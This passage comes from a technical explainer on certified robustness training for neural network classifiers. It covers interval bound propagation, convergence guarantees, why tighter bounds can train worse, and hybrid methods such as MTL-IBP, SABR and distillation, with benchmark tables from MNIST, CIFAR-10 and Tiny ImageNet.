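With the logistic loss, S can't keep falling at that rate. The loss's slope is never larger than its value, so S falls at a speed of at most ΛS², where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. Since Λ is bounded, S eventually shrinks no faster than 1/t. The theorem still holds because it requires only that S fall below log 2, and the lower bound on H's eigenvalues guarantees this within a time of order (S(0) + n)/λ₀.

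The width matters because H has to stay close to its starting value. For a fixed input dimension, each weight vector moves at a speed of order n/√m, so a wider network can train for a time of order √m before H changes too much. The radius matters because it raises the starting loss. Interval bounds add up the uncertainty of all hidden units instead of letting it cancel, and the average of u_i at the start is

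−√m · rd/√(2π).

S(0) therefore also grows like √m, and so does the time needed to reduce it. Extra width helps only if the radius r is small enough that the available time grows faster than the time needed, and for larger r the proof fails at every width.

Wang, Shi and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two-layer networks to tell twos from fives in MNIST. At r = 0.04, the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. With the theorem's initialisation, the margin bound for such a network starts at about −3,500. At larger radii the error was close to 50%, the rate of random guessing. The researchers suspect that a very small λ₀ is the cause, but it could also be the pressure to shrink weights, as in the example with w. These runs kept r fixed, whereas practical methods usually raise it gradually from zero.

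### Does the proof for arbitrary attacks carry over?

Gao and colleagues remark in a single sentence that their convergence analysis extends to certified training. But Wang, Shi and colleagues write that analyses of adversarial training need a concrete perturbation and so don't apply to interval bound propagation (IBP).

Taken literally, the theorem of Gao and colleagues doesn't apply, because its attack must return a point of X_i, and usually no single input attains the interval bound. For two-layer networks, however, their argument can be repaired. The formula for u_i is the exact worst case against an adversary who may give each hidden unit a different input from X_i. Hold those m inputs fixed. The output is still a sum with one term per unit, so with a smooth, increasing activation function it is still almost linear in the weights. No choice of inputs made against θ_t can push another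 network's loss above that network's own interval bound. The distance argument then gives

min_t Φ_B(θ_t) ≤ min_θ Φ_B(θ) + τ,

where the minimum on the right is over the ball around the starting weights.

So the remark is right for two layers, but the guarantee is much less useful than it looks. The original theorem compared training with the smallest robust loss in the ball, which can be low, but the smallest interval bound in the ball is high when the network is wide. This is because the margin bound starts at a negative value of order √m · rd, and moving the weights a distance R raises it by at most a fixed multiple of R. Initializing the units in pairs doesn't help, because each pair relu(wx) − relu(wx) outputs zero but still has a nonzero interval. For the guarantee to stay informative as the network widens, r has to shrink like 1/√m.

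Deep networks would need more work, because IBP can allow values in later layers that no input produces, and the existing proof of near-linearity doesn't cover such values.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

A tighter bound seems likely to fix wasted shrinking. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, 2021) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at r = 0.3 with each of five kinds of bound, and certified each resulting network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness on a separate, ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

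| Bound | Tightness | Continuous in θ | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, gave the best network. The comparison with hBox is the most striking because hBox is provably tighter than IBP at every θ. hBox certifies every example that IBP certifies, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox, but gradient descent did.

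Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter bounds, the first of which is discontinuity. hBox treats a ReLU exactly when the sign of its input is the same for every allowed x, and uses an interval otherwise. Take relu(x + w) − relu(x + w), again with x in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 1, hBox's lower bound on this difference is −(1 + w). At w = 1 both units are always on, so the two terms cancel and the bound jumps from almost −2 to 0. But between −1 and 1 the bound rises as w falls, so gradient ascent moves away from the jump and stops at w = −1, where the bound is also 0 but both units are off.

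The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. DeepZ and CROWN bound an undecided ReLU with sloping lines. For inputs in [l, u], the upper line has slope u/(u − l), where l and u both depend on the weights. These ratios compound from layer to layer. With two ReLU layers and 100 units per layer, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the size of a step in the first layer's weights. Under IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in the step size. A more complicated function can have more local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

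The explanation fits most of the results, but five bounds are a small sample, and there are exceptions. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, a dense network trained with CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% certified accuracy, compared with 40.4% for IBP, even though CROWN-IBP (R) has both faults.

In a more controlled test, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, which gave 80.0% accuracy. They then replaced the constant 1 with a sawtooth function that varies between 0 and 1, which makes the bound tighter but discontinuous. Accuracy rose to 81.8% when the sawtooth had few jumps but fell to 57.0% when it had a thousand times as many. A tighter bound can therefore give worse training results, but the finer sawtooth also makes the bound about 500 times steeper between jumps, which could account for some of the drop.

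### Mixing attacks and bounds

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all the leading certified training methods now combine IBP with adversarial training. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α)Φ_A + αΦ_B

for some α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the score differences before computing the loss. SABR runs IBP on a small box around the attacked input instead of on the whole perturbation set.

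The example in which minimizing Φ_B drove w to zero shows why mixing can help. Every input in the set has the same loss, so Φ_A = Φ, and the mixture is smallest at w = 2 log((1 − α)/α) for any α below 1/2. With α = 0.1, w is 4.4 and the correct label leads by 2.2 on every input in the set. A complete verifier can certify this network, but IBP can't, because its lower bound on the lead is −2.2.

Because losses are never negative, Φ is at most the mixture divided by α, but this bound gives little information when α is small. The mixture without that division is not an upper bound on Φ. Researchers therefore run a complete verifier after training, usually with a time limit.

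De Palma improved CC-IBP by adding a teacher, a network of the same architecture that had gone through adversarial training. The new network learns to match the teacher's last hidden layer as well as to lower its own loss. These are average accuracies over six runs:

| Images and radius | Method | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
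| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With teacher | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With teacher | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | With teacher | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |

The teachers were much harder to certify than the networks they helped to train. On Tiny ImageNet the verifier certified about half as many images for the teacher, and on CIFAR-10 it certified almost none. At r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one teacher classified 78.16% of test images correctly without an attack and 41.62% under AutoAttack. With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first 500. The network trained with that teacher's help classified 55.13% correctly without an attack and 36.80% under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.8% of the same 500 images. The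 teacher may well be the more robust of the two, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 42%, while the other network's is known to within about a point.

Some of the apparent progress in certified training comes from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods with the same search budget and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At small radii, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, stayed ahead, and retuning improved both. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP gained about two points in both clean and certified accuracy over earlier results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, plain IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy is the priority, and the methods differed only modestly.

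Kaulen and colleagues also chose their settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose them on held-out training images instead, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR-10 got worse, so published accuracies obtained by tuning on test data are probably too high.
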